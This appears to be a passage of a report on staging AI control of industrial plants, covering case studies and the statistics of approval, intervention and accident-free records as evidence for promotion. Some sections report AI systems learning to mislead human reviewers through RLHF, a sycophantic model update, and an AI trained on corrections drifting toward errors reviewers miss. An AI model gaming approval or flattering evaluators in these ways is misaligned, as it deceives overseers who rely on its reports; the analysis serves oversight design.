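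The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances that boil at similar temperatures. Two valves help keep the liquid in the column at the right level and determine how well the plant uses waste heat. Product quality falls if the level fluctuates, and using too much steam wastes money. Conventional controllers couldn't handle sudden changes in the weather, so operators had been setting the valves by hand.

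The handover went through several steps:

1. The AI learned to control a simulated column, which the companies had built from the plant's design information.
2. Engineers compared its decisions with past operating data and looked at what it would have done when problems occurred.
3. They tested it on live data. They asked whether it was stable, whether the product met its specification, and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions.
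4. The AI then set the valves itself. The existing safety interlocks stayed in place, and the companies had a plan for AI malfunctions.

Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a later account based on interviews with plant staff, adds that operators entered the AI's valve settings into the plant's control system themselves before the AI had direct control. This resembles Wei's stage 2, but on a much smaller scale. Operators could compare each suggestion with what they would have done and soon see the result in the plant.

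The project lasted 18 months and ended with 840 hours (35 days) of continuous AI control. Yokogawa reports that the column made only good product and needed "basically, no human intervention". According to the interviews, however, operators phoned a colleague several times during the 35 days to ask if they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways that hadn't occurred to them. A count of interventions would miss these calls unless someone then stopped the AI. The operators have since become comfortable with the system.

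After a maintenance shutdown, the test continued for most of a year, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted the AI in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports stable control through outside temperature changes of about 40 °C and 40 percent less steam than under manual control. The long run is much better evidence than the first 35 days because it includes both summer and winter. The steam figure is less certain because it compares the AI with earlier manual operation, and the release doesn't describe how the companies allowed for other differences between the two periods.

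The accounts also differ on which AI was tested. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa cites as a strength that the same model could stay in use after the plant was changed during a shutdown. The interview account describes a modified, more stable version that began work in April 2022, after the shutdown. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns, but if they refer to the same one, the original 35-day test used an earlier version than the one that began work in April 2022.

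If the AI fails, staff can stop it and return to the normal control system. Operators normally controlled these two valves by hand, using their own judgement, so this fallback works only while they stay in practice.

Yokogawa later used the same learning method at a larger site. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several AI controllers were directly running acid gas removal at the Fadhili Gas Plant of Aramco, the Saudi energy company. This process uses an amine solution to strip acidic gases from natural gas. Yokogawa calls these learned controllers "AI agents", but the announcement mentions no language models. The company trained the controllers and evaluated their reliability on a simulator, then connected them to its existing control system at the plant so that the established safety functions still applied.

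The companies introduced the controllers in three phases, each covering more of the process, until the AI controlled its core. Yokogawa doesn't disclose the criteria for moving from one phase to the next. Initial results were a 10 to 15 percent reduction in amine and steam use, about 5 percent less electricity use and an unquantified "significant decrease" in manual intervention. Fadhili is good evidence that a major operator gave AI this authority, but the performance results are preliminary because a detailed evaluation was still under way at the time of the announcement.

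### How Google moved from recommendations to direct control

The best-known early example of this kind of handover comes from Google's data centres, which aren't factories but pose a similar control problem in their cooling systems. Google's AI began in 2016 by recommending changes to the cooling equipment, which data-centre managers could accept or refuse. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) put the resulting savings in cooling energy at around 40 percent.

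Google then let the AI control cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the idea came from the operators. They had learned useful practices from the AI's recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment, but carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The direct system reads thousands of sensors every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and few companies would pay someone to review each resulting action carefully.

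This is a reason for removing approval that has little to do with reliability. Review may become more expensive as the AI becomes more active, and the pressure to drop it can build whether or not the AI has earned more trust. Gamble and Gao give no approval rate or error rate that justified the change. They do describe what took the place of human review:

- The AI rejects actions when it has low confidence that they are good.
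- Software checks the remaining actions against safety limits that the operators defined.
- The data centre's own control system checks them again before acting.
- Operators can leave AI control at any time, and conventional rules then take over.

When Google let the AI act without approval, it also narrowed the range of conditions in which the AI could optimise, and accepted lower energy savings as a result. Over nine months of direct control, the improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12 to about 30 percent. The two reports don't establish a common baseline, so comparing this figure with the earlier 40 percent doesn't show that recommendations worked better than direct control.

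Later experiments made a fairer comparison. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz, 2022) describes work by DeepMind and Google with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems. The researchers ran live A/B tests at two sites, comparing the AI with Trane's existing controller. The AI saved about 9 percent of energy at one site and 13 percent at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the sites as a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. Whenever the AI had no safe action, it handed control back to the conventional operating sequence.

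These savings are smaller than Google's, but the evidence is stronger because the existing controller ran as a direct comparison. The survey counts this as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, but excludes Google's data centres unless a public primary source shows that their system used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control.

### Language-model agents in 2026

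The systems above are all learned controllers. There is far less evidence from production for agents built on language models. In *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*, Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026) screened 2,341 publications and analysed the 88 that met their criteria. Three quarters described systems at the prototype or early validation stage. Only eight (9.1 percent) had evidence oriented towards deployment. The systems' most common purposes were helping users, monitoring and process optimisation.

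TechTarget's *Industrial AI agents are not autonomous equipment* likewise reports that industrial agents mostly coordinate work around machines, for example by deciding which technician or spare part a job needs, and that their use in production remains limited.

#### Tests on real equipment

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language-model agents change setpoints on a working plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The plant produces very dry air for a test chamber. It uses commercial industrial equipment and several research groups rely on it daily, but it doesn't make a product for sale. In 12 of 14 live runs, the agents brought the variable they were controlling into its target range.

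Every command went through a fixed safety layer. This software checked whether the agent had permission to change that setting, whether the value was within range and whether a person had recently changed anything on the plant. It also limited the size of each step and the total change per hour, and enforced a wait between changes. If a command passed, the software wrote the new value, read it back from the controller and logged the result. The agents could still make poor choices within the limits, but a misread display couldn't lead them to raise a temperature by 50 degrees.

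Fourteen runs are too few to establish a dependable success rate. In a larger part of the study, Joo and Kim gave four models nine tasks based on recorded plant data and real incidents. When given a detailed description of the plant, the models avoided the most plausible misjudgement about 20 percentage points more often. They used lessons from earlier incidents when these were in their instructions, but seldom when they had to search the operating journal for them. A factory therefore shouldn't assume that an agent knows about a past fault just because the report is stored on the server.

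*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports a feasibility test on a modular production system. A digital twin turned plant data into descriptions of events, and language model agents responded with commands that software passed to the machines. The test shows that this connection can work, but a feasibility test gives little indication of how often the agents would make a costly mistake over months of production.

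#### What simulations add

Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, tested language-model agents in a simulated factory with six machine modules, each with its own agent. They compared different ways of organising the agents over nine production challenges, some of which involved hardware faults that the machines did not report. The agents diagnosed faults without explicit instructions for handling them, which is an advantage over a fixed program, which can handle only the failures its programmer foresaw.

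A Swedish trial had a much worse result. Elektroniktidningen's *Ingen AI-agent upptäckte den felaktiga sensorn* ("No AI agent discovered the faulty sensor") describes a simulated sawmill at the research institute RISE, where agents monitored a timber dryer and could request actions within set limits. When a moisture sensor gradually began to give false readings, none of the tested models identified the fault. The simulated timber was damaged, and no alarm sounded.

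The two trials used different agents and different faults, so they don't give a general rate of fault detection. Like the unnoticed by-product in *Safe-SDL*, the sawmill fault could go unrecorded as an incident, here because the log may depend on the same sensor that misleads the AI.

#### Announcements and prototypes

Industrial companies still have people approve consequential actions by AI agents. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (Guerin, Dehoux and Nakhla, 2026) describes a prototype for remote operation centres at the mining company Eramet. The prototype is designed to take no destructive action without human approval and to leave millisecond-scale control to existing controllers. The paper reports preliminary observations of cost and response time from four queries, and leaves a controlled evaluation for later.

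Rockwell Automation, an American maker of industrial controllers, presented a more ambitious product, FactoryTalk Conductor, at its Automation Fair 2026. According to iProUP's *Cómo la IA empieza a programar máquinas en fábricas*, a Spanish-language news report, the platform will coordinate agents that prepare changes to machine programs and test them in simulation. Engineers will review the changes before they reach production. Rockwell expects to start selling the platform in the first quarter of 2027, so there are no operating results from customers yet.

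The same report cites a Rockwell survey of 1,560 manufacturing leaders in 17 countries, which found that 34 percent of operations already use AI. This figure does not measure how much control AI has over production, because it could include AI that only summarises maintenance reports as well as AI that sets oven temperatures.

### Did any company use thresholds like Wei's?

None of these accounts reports an approval, intervention or incident threshold that an AI had to meet before receiving more authority. Companies may have used such thresholds without publishing them, particularly where the only public account is a press release. But a factory that adopts Wei's 85 percent approval rate or 5 percent intervention rate can't cite a published deployment in which that threshold worked.

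Liveline comes closest to the staged handover described in this report. It uses numerical thresholds, adjusts its retraining criteria for each plant and considers operators' preferences, but its thresholds apply to a controller's predicted performance. At the JSR plant, the companies asked whether veteran operators were satisfied. This resembles an approval test, but the published account doesn't include how many operators had to agree or how often.

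These companies could plausibly do without an approval rate because engineers can judge a learned controller directly by steam use, product quality or the level of liquid in a column. But faults in the control programs and line layouts of Wei's stage 2 can stay hidden, so approval would be one of the few measures available early on. None of the language-model agents described here has yet built up a record of approvals on a working production line.

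## What do approval and intervention rates measure?

An approval rate is the share of an AI's proposals that engineers accept, so it depends on the engineers as well as the AI. A good AI with careful reviewers and a poor AI with careless ones can both have an approval rate of about 87 percent. An intervention rate has the same weakness, and it also falls when people watch less. To interpret either figure, a company needs to know how many of the AI's mistakes its reviewers catch.

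### Rates and their denominators

The direct approval, modification and rejection rates are the percentages of reviewed proposals that engineers accept unchanged, change before using, and refuse, so together they add up to 100 percent. But a company can easily use a different denominator without mentioning it. Suppose the AI at the soldering oven drafts 1,000 recipe changes in a quarter. Engineers review 800 of them, accept 640 unchanged, modify 96 and refuse 64. The other 200 expire because a customer cancels the order or nobody reviews them in time.

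| What the company counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged, out of all drafted | 640 ÷ 1,000 | 64% |
| Accepted unchanged, out of all reviewed | 640 ÷ 800 | 80% |
| Accepted unchanged, leaving out modified proposals | 640 ÷ 704 | 91% |
| Accepted with or without changes, out of all reviewed | 736 ÷ 800 | 92% |

Only the 80 percent figure is the direct approval rate, and it is below the 85 percent that Wei requires. A company that reported 92 percent instead would pass the gate, even though that figure includes 96 recipes that engineers had to repair.

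The approval rate depends just as much on the size of a proposal. Suppose the oven has seven heated zones and every recipe the AI drafts has one wrong zone temperature. Engineers who judge whole recipes accept none, but if the software submits each zone temperature separately, they accept six out of seven, or 86 percent, and the same AI passes. The company should therefore define a proposal before it starts counting. Settings that take effect together, such as the temperatures in a recipe, belong in one proposal.

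The main choice for an intervention rate is whether to divide by decisions or by time. At 1,000 decisions a day, a 5 percent intervention rate is 50 interventions a day, or one about every 29 minutes around the clock, so an engineer would have to stay close to the line. At 20 decisions a day, 5 percent is one intervention a day, and at one decision a week it is roughly one every 20 weeks. A company that wants to reduce staffing needs both the rate per decision, which shows how often people disagree with the AI, and the rate per hour, which shows how much of their time interventions take up.

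A count of interventions also doesn't measure how long each one lasts. Switching the AI off for a night shift, which leaves people running the oven for eight hours, counts the same as cancelling a single setpoint change. Recording the hours under human control would show the difference.

Finally, a rejection should stop the proposed action. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a long technical review of AI systems that write software, Jarmak (2026) warns that when a review is purely advisory, an action can still go ahead after its rejection is recorded. If an engineer's rejection only adds a comment to the log, the rejection rate measures how often engineers disagree with the AI, not how often they stop it.

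### How a good AI and a poor one get the same approval rate

Three quantities determine the approval rate:

- **e**, the AI's error rate, is the share of its proposals that are wrong.
- **d**, the detection rate, is the share of wrong proposals that a reviewer notices and therefore doesn't accept unchanged.
- **f**, the false rejection rate, is the share of right proposals that a reviewer changes or refuses anyway.

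Right proposals make up a share 1 − e of the total, and reviewers accept a share 1 − f of them. Wrong proposals make up a share e, and reviewers miss a share 1 − d of them. Adding the two kinds of accepted proposal gives the direct approval rate, A:

A = (1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − d)

Two hypothetical factories each review 1,000 proposals. One has a fairly good AI and careful reviewers. The other has an AI that makes three times as many errors, and its reviewers miss most of them.

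| | Careful reviewers | Careless reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, e | 10% | 30% |
| Detection rate, d | 90% | 40% |
| False rejection rate, f | 5% | 2% |
| Right proposals accepted | 855 | 686 |
| Wrong proposals accepted | 10 | 180 |
| Direct approval rate, A | 86.5% | 86.6% |
| Share of accepted proposals that are wrong | about 1% | about 21% |

Both factories pass an 85 percent gate, although one lets 10 wrong recipes through to the oven and the other lets through 180. The approval rate alone does not show which factory is which. If anything, the worse factory looks slightly better on this measure, because its reviewers also refuse fewer good proposals.

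The formula can be rearranged to show what the approval rate does reveal:

A = 1 − f − e(d − f)

The error rate affects A only through the gap between d and f, which is how well reviewers distinguish wrong proposals from right ones. If they refuse 10 percent of both, the gap is zero and A is 90 percent whatever the AI does. If the company can measure d and f, it can work backwards to the error rate:

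e = (1 − f − A) ÷ (d − f)

The formula simplifies by treating every proposal as either right or wrong, when a recipe can be mediocre. It also doesn't account for engineers sometimes changing a sound proposal to suit their habits. It needs a standard for wrong proposals that is independent of the reviewers, such as the defects that inspection finds after soldering. Liveline's operator-agreement score has a similar limit, because settings close to past ones aren't necessarily right.

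### Do reviewers stay alert?

The worked example treats d as fixed, but in real reviews it tends to fall as people get used to an AI that is usually right. Researchers call this automation complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire to measure the tendency, describes three elements common to definitions of complacency: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than they should, and performs worse as a result. They may miss a failure, react too late or follow a misleading signal.

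Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experimental evidence in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Experts are susceptible too, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. Process engineers who review proposals between alarms, meetings and changeovers are therefore at risk. More experience with the review screen won't necessarily help them, but protected time for reviewing might.

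Complacency is also more likely when the automation is highly reliable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment that varied this reliability. People detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task manually.

A better AI can therefore weaken the review of its own proposals. Suppose the AI in the careful factory improves until only 2 percent of its proposals are wrong, and the reviewers relax until they catch only 40 percent of errors. Out of 1,000 proposals, 20 are now wrong and 12 of those reach the oven, compared with 10 before, even though the AI makes one fifth as many errors. If f has dropped to 2 percent, the approval rate rises from 86.5 to about 97 percent.

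#### What users of a coding agent approve

Some of the largest recent measurements come from software. In manual mode, Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic that writes and runs programs, asks the user to approve actions such as running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests.

The company also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command came early in a session and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more other requests.

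These results fit the theory of complacency well, but there are reasons not to apply the 13.6 percent to a factory. The testers worked in a practice environment where a mistake would not harm anything of their own. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who click through requests quickly may also have been more likely to reach the fiftieth. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It used the study to support replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

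Under the formula, the 97 percent approval rate is compatible with very different error rates. If users catch 13.6 percent of wrong actions and never refuse a right one, a 3 percent refusal rate means that 22 percent of the actions are wrong. If nearly all the refusals are of harmless actions, almost none of the agent's actions are wrong. At the same detection rate, an AI that was wrong every time would have an approval rate of 86.4 percent and would pass Wei's gate. Engineers would surely become suspicious of an AI that ruined every batch, but they might not if the damage took months to appear.

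The 97 percent approval rate also leaves out every request that users have chosen not to see. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users have at some point bypassed the permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (instructions to the computer's operating system). A factory's approval rate will have the same gap if engineers can switch off tedious reviews.

The same users behave differently when the agent shows them a plan before it starts work, rejecting 39 percent of plans. A user may reject a sound plan because they want something else, but the contrast suggests that people engage more with a few meaningful choices than with a long series of small ones. A factory could try asking engineers to review the AI's soldering plan for the whole shift, with limits on each setting, instead of 200 separate setpoint changes.

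#### When approval exists only on paper

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes a standard way for banks to document how much an AI agent may do. Under the proposal, an agent counts as working under human approval only if the approval log shows that people take time over its proposals and sometimes edit or refuse them. If the log shows reflexive acceptance, the bank must classify the agent at the next level of autonomy, where it handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure.

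On this view, a factory in Wei's stage 2 could come close to stage 3 without anyone deciding that it should. The software would still require a signature for every recipe, but the AI would in effect be making the decisions.

Engineers approve good proposals quickly and seldom edit them, so an excellent AI produces the same log as a careless reviewer. Fast approvals are a reason to investigate, but a company needs to test d directly to find out whether the AI is excellent or the reviewers are careless.

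### Planting known errors

Weber and Taneja recommend the most direct test, which is to plant errors in the review queue and count how many the engineers catch. Hsu and colleagues propose a version in which software intercepts the planted actions before they take effect. Neither paper reports results.

At the oven, the procedure could work like this:

1. A senior engineer takes 50 good recipes and puts a realistic error into each, such as a peak temperature too low for the solder alloy. The engineer also picks 50 recipes that are known to be good.
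2. Software mixes these 100 recipes into the normal queue over several weeks, without marking them.
3. Reviewers accept, modify or refuse them as usual. The software holds back every planted recipe, whatever they decide, and tells them soon afterwards.
4. The company calculates d from the bad recipes and f from the good ones, and leaves all 100 out of the approval rate.

Suppose the reviewers catch 30 of the 50 bad recipes and refuse 2 of the 50 good ones, so d is 60 percent and f is 4 percent. If engineers approve 86 percent of the AI's ordinary proposals, its error rate is (1 − 0.04 − 0.86) ÷ (0.60 − 0.04), or about 18 percent. About 8 percent of the recipes they approved are wrong, which gives the company a reason to delay a promotion that the approval rate had seemed to justify.

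This estimate depends on the planted errors being about as hard to catch as the AI's real ones. But people plant the mistakes they can think of, and an AI's real mistakes may be stranger or harder to spot. If the planted errors are easier to catch, the test overstates d and makes the AI look better than it is. Some errors also aren't visible in a proposal. For example, a recipe based on readings from a drifting temperature sensor can look sensible, so even an alert engineer will approve it.

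The number of defects in a test also affects how well it measures detection. In Jarmak's example, 20 of 1,000 items are defective. An ordinary sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so a single miss would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Planting 40 defects gives a steadier figure, although sampling error remains. But reviewers who suddenly see many more defects than usual may become more alert, so the result may not reflect how they normally work. Spreading the planted defects over a long period reduces this effect but delays the result.

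Reviewers who know that the company plants errors may also pay more attention every day, which would improve safety as long as the tests continue. If the company stops the tests after promoting the AI, the measured d no longer applies.

When nearly everything passes, it can be misleading to measure instead how often two engineers agree when they review the same proposals. Two reviewers who accept everything without reading it would agree every time. In another of Jarmak's examples, two reviewers both accept 85 out of 100 items, both refuse 5 and disagree about 10, so they agree 90 percent of the time. But each accepts 90 percent of the items, so they would agree on 82 percent by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

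### How interventions can fall without better decisions

Once the AI acts without approval, an engineer can intervene only in decisions that they actually look at. If they look at a share *w* of all decisions, the intervention rate per decision, I, is:

I = w × [ed + (1 − e)f]

In the careful factory, e is 10 percent, d is 90 percent and f is 5 percent. If engineers look at every decision, they intervene in 135 out of 1,000: 90 wrong decisions and 45 right ones. The intervention rate is 13.5 percent, well above Wei's 5 percent limit for stage 3.

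Now suppose the engineers look at only 35 percent of decisions. The intervention rate drops to 4.7 percent and the factory meets that part of the milestone, although the AI hasn't changed. The number of wrong decisions that take effect rises from 10 to nearly 70 in every 1,000.

Wei's instruction to intervene less in stage 3 could have this effect. He sensibly wants trust to rest on the AI's validated performance and its ability to explain its decisions. But the intervention rate is one of the figures the company would use to judge that performance, so deliberately lowering it makes it unreliable evidence.

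A company could avoid this by separating the people who run the line from the people who measure it. Line engineers would intervene as little as they were told to. A second group would review a random sample of logged decisions, without knowing what the line engineers did, and record which ones they would have stopped. The share they would have stopped is a much better indicator because it doesn't depend on how closely anyone was watching, though it still depends on how well the second group finds errors.

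An intervention rate can also rise for good reasons. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's supervision of Claude Code changes as they gain experience. New users let it run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Yet experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5 percent for new users. New users mostly checked each action before it happened, so they had less reason to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and stepped in when they wanted to redirect it.

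If the company had promoted the agent whenever interruptions fell, it would have drawn the wrong conclusion from its most experienced users. In the same study, however, average interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This fall is more convincing because a separate measure of results improved at the same time. Per-turn and per-session rates can't be compared directly, though, since a session may contain many turns and users may change how they divide up their work.

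People often intervene for reasons other than correcting a bad decision. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. But 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, 7 percent because the user already had enough help to continue alone, and 5 percent because the user had changed the requirements. These percentages are approximate because an AI model sorted the reasons. If a planner cancels a recipe change because a customer has withdrawn the order, the factory should record the cancellation but not count it against the AI.

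### What California learned from driverless cars

California had a similar indicator for years. Companies testing driverless cars on its roads had to report disengagements, occasions when the car leaves autonomous mode and a person takes over. It was natural to treat the miles driven per disengagement as a score.

The number of miles per disengagement depends on where the cars drive and how cautious their drivers are. Suppose one company drives 100,000 miles on quiet suburban roads with 10 disengagements, and another drives 20,000 miles in a busy city centre with 20. The suburban company has 10,000 miles per disengagement and the city company only 1,000, but this doesn't show which car drives better. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt will also get a worse score than one that tells them to wait.

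California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has dropped the requirement. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old rule covered any deactivation of autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones, and that the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. The department wanted data on performance problems, not on operational decisions or conservative safety practices.

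California's new autonomous vehicle rules date from 28 April 2026, and the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls them the most significant update since 2018. Companies now report a takeover during testing only when the driver was responding to a relevant system failure, which the California DMV defines as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* adds that companies must report data on hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles travelled, and that the rules expand collision reporting.

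The new measure also has a weakness, because someone has to decide whether a system failure caused the takeover, and the company has an interest in the answer. It may be unclear whether a system has failed when all the car's parts work but it chooses a dangerous gap in traffic. Stakeholders proposed the narrower measure partly to avoid burdensome reporting, which is a fair concern, but a narrower report can omit early warnings.

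A factory can use both approaches because it can easily keep a complete log of its own. It can record every intervention with a reason, and separately track events that don't depend on anyone's willingness to intervene. The equivalent of hard braking might be a sudden reversal of a setpoint or a switch to the fallback controller. A stopped line is similar to an immobilised vehicle, and boards soldered are a reasonable substitute for miles. If interventions fall while these events hold steady or increase, the likely reason is that engineers have become less willing to intervene, rather than that the AI has improved.

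### When approval becomes the goal

So far, the AI and the reviewers have had no reason to influence the indicators, but they will if the company trains the AI on approvals or rewards its staff for them. A measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target, an effect often called Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart.

Weber and Taneja's system uses an expert's corrections both to decide whether to promote an agent and to teach it. The system stores each correction as an example of what the expert prefers, uses it to steer later outputs within hours and may eventually use it to retrain the model. This is an efficient way to learn from an expert, but it means that the agent's promotion and its learning both depend on corrections that cover only the errors the expert noticed.

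Too much heat in the oven discolours a board, which an engineer can anticipate from the recipe and see on the first boards. Slightly too little heat leaves weak joints that may pass inspection. If, for example, reviewers catch 90 percent of recipes that are too hot but only 10 percent of those that are slightly too cool, and never refuse a good one, training on their corrections pushes the AI towards cooler recipes.

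| Per 1,000 recipes | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Too hot | 150 | 20 |
| Slightly too cool | 50 | 80 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 140 | 26 |
| Direct approval rate | 86% | 97% |
| Wrong recipes accepted | 60 | 74 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why the problem is hard to notice. The AI has improved, halving its total errors from 200 to 100, and the approval rate has risen by 11 points. Yet more bad recipes reach production than before, and they are the kind that customers discover.

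Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed a similar effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The researchers gave people a few minutes to judge the model's answers to reading questions and programming tasks, using answers from before and after this training. The training made the model no better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming tasks. In the approval formula, d fell while e did not improve. Some incorrect programs passed the evaluators' simple tests, and the code had become harder to read. Engineers who review AI-written control scripts under time pressure would face much the same difficulty.

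A related problem later appeared in a commercial product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and believed this had helped weaken the signal that kept flattery in check. Early tests with users had looked favourable, though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Both cases show that approval can rise while quality stays level or declines, without anyone intending it. They involve chat and coding, however, so they don't show how often a factory AI would develop the same fault.

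People can also distort the figures. If engineers receive a bonus when the AI reaches the next stage, they have a reason to approve a doubtful recipe and quietly correct it an hour later. The log then records a direct approval and a separate edit. Counting any change within, say, 24 hours as a modification would close this loophole. Interventions can also go uncounted if someone records them as maintenance.

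Engineers can also have an incentive to refuse good proposals. Wei acknowledges that moving from doing the work to reviewing it changes their authority and sense of achievement. Some may resent the change or fear for their jobs. Refusing good proposals raises f and could keep a capable AI from ever passing the gate. A poor AI would also have a low approval rate, but planted good recipes would help the company tell the two cases apart.

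A company can reduce these pressures by rewarding reviewers for the planted errors they find rather than the proposals they approve. The person who signs off on a promotion should not receive a bonus that depends on it. For the AI, the most useful safeguard is to keep at least one measure out of its training, such as the planted-error results or the defects in boards that customers return. The AI can't learn to satisfy a measure it isn't trained on, but engineers can gradually bring the same problem back if they keep adjusting the system until that measure improves.

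## How much can a few months of operation prove?

Three months without an accident are good evidence that an AI doesn't cause accidents much more than once a month, but not that it causes fewer than one a year. An AI that causes two a year has about a 60 percent chance of going three months without one. An approval rate based on a few dozen decisions is similarly imprecise. A company can learn more from the same months by adding other evidence, but a record predicts future performance only while conditions stay the same, and promoting the AI changes them.

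### Percentages from 30 or 100 decisions

In the software roadmap by Baqar and colleagues, an agent leaves the lowest tier with 26 correct recommendations out of 30, or 86.7 percent. The company wants to know the AI's long-run rate, and 30 decisions give only a rough idea of it. A 95 percent confidence interval expresses how rough. It comes from a method whose ranges contain the true rate in about 95 out of 100 samples. One standard version, the Wilson interval, includes every rate *p* that satisfies:

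|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p̂ is the observed share and *n* is the number of decisions. The right-hand side is the gap that luck could plausibly explain. For 26 out of 30, the interval runs from 70.3 to 94.7 percent, so the AI could be wrong in anywhere from about one decision in twenty to three in ten.

| Correct decisions | Observed rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 26 of 30 | 86.7% | 70% to 95% |
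| 260 of 300 | 86.7% | 82% to 90% |
| 2,600 of 3,000 | 86.7% | 85% to 88% |

Ten times as many decisions make the interval only about three times narrower. At an observed rate of 86.7 percent, the AI would need roughly 1,760 decisions for the interval's lower limit to reach 85 percent. With 30 decisions, it would need a perfect score to reach that level, since even 29 out of 30 gives a lower limit of 83 percent.

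Repeated attempts make a small sample weaker evidence. An AI that is right 75 percent of the time has about a 10 percent chance of getting at least 26 of 30 decisions right. If the company tests it on 30 new decisions every month, its chance of passing at least once in a year is about 71 percent. The company can avoid this by counting every decision since the last change to the AI, including those from failed attempts.

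The top gate in the same roadmap also requires 100 deployments without a policy violation. If each deployment has a probability *p* of a violation, the chance of none in 100 is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.0295

The agent could therefore still violate policy in about 3 percent of deployments. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials approximates this upper limit, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. To rule out a violation rate above 1 percent, a factory needs about 300 decisions without a violation. To rule out a rate above 0.1 percent, it needs about 3,000.

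### Three months without an accident

The same reasoning works for time. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, model a program that receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability *p*. Over T hours, its chance of running without a failure is (1 − p)ᴷᵀ, which is very close to e^(−KpT) when *p* is small. Kp is the failure rate per hour, λ, so the 95 percent upper limit follows in two steps:

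e^(−λT) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ T ≈ 3 ÷ T

Three months of continuous running without an accident is 2,190 hours, which gives an upper limit of 1.4 accidents per 1,000 hours, or about one a month. Six months without an accident halves that limit to about one every two months.

Wei uses three accident-free months as part of the gate at the end of stage 2. The chance that an AI would pass this part depends on how often it really causes accidents:

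| Real accident rate | Chance of three clean months | Chance of six clean months |
|---|---|---|
| One a month | 5% | 0.2% |
| One every three months | 37% | 14% |
| One a year | 78% | 61% |
| One every ten years | 98% | 95% |

The gate would stop nearly every AI that causes an accident each month, but it hardly distinguishes AIs that cause one accident a year from those that cause one a decade. A factory owner would probably care a great deal about that difference.

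Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, turn the record into a forecast. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system with T clean hours will run for another *t* hours without failing is:

T ÷ (T + t)

After three clean months, the chance that the next three will also be clean is 50 percent, and the chance that the next 12 will be is 20 percent. This forecast is consistent with the 3/T rule, which gives a rate that the AI probably doesn't exceed, because the forecast averages over all the rates that could have produced the record.

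Both calculations depend on whether the company counts calendar time or operating hours. A line that runs 40 hours a week accumulates only 520 operating hours in three months. If the company then switches to continuous running, those 520 hours without an accident are still consistent with about four accidents a month.

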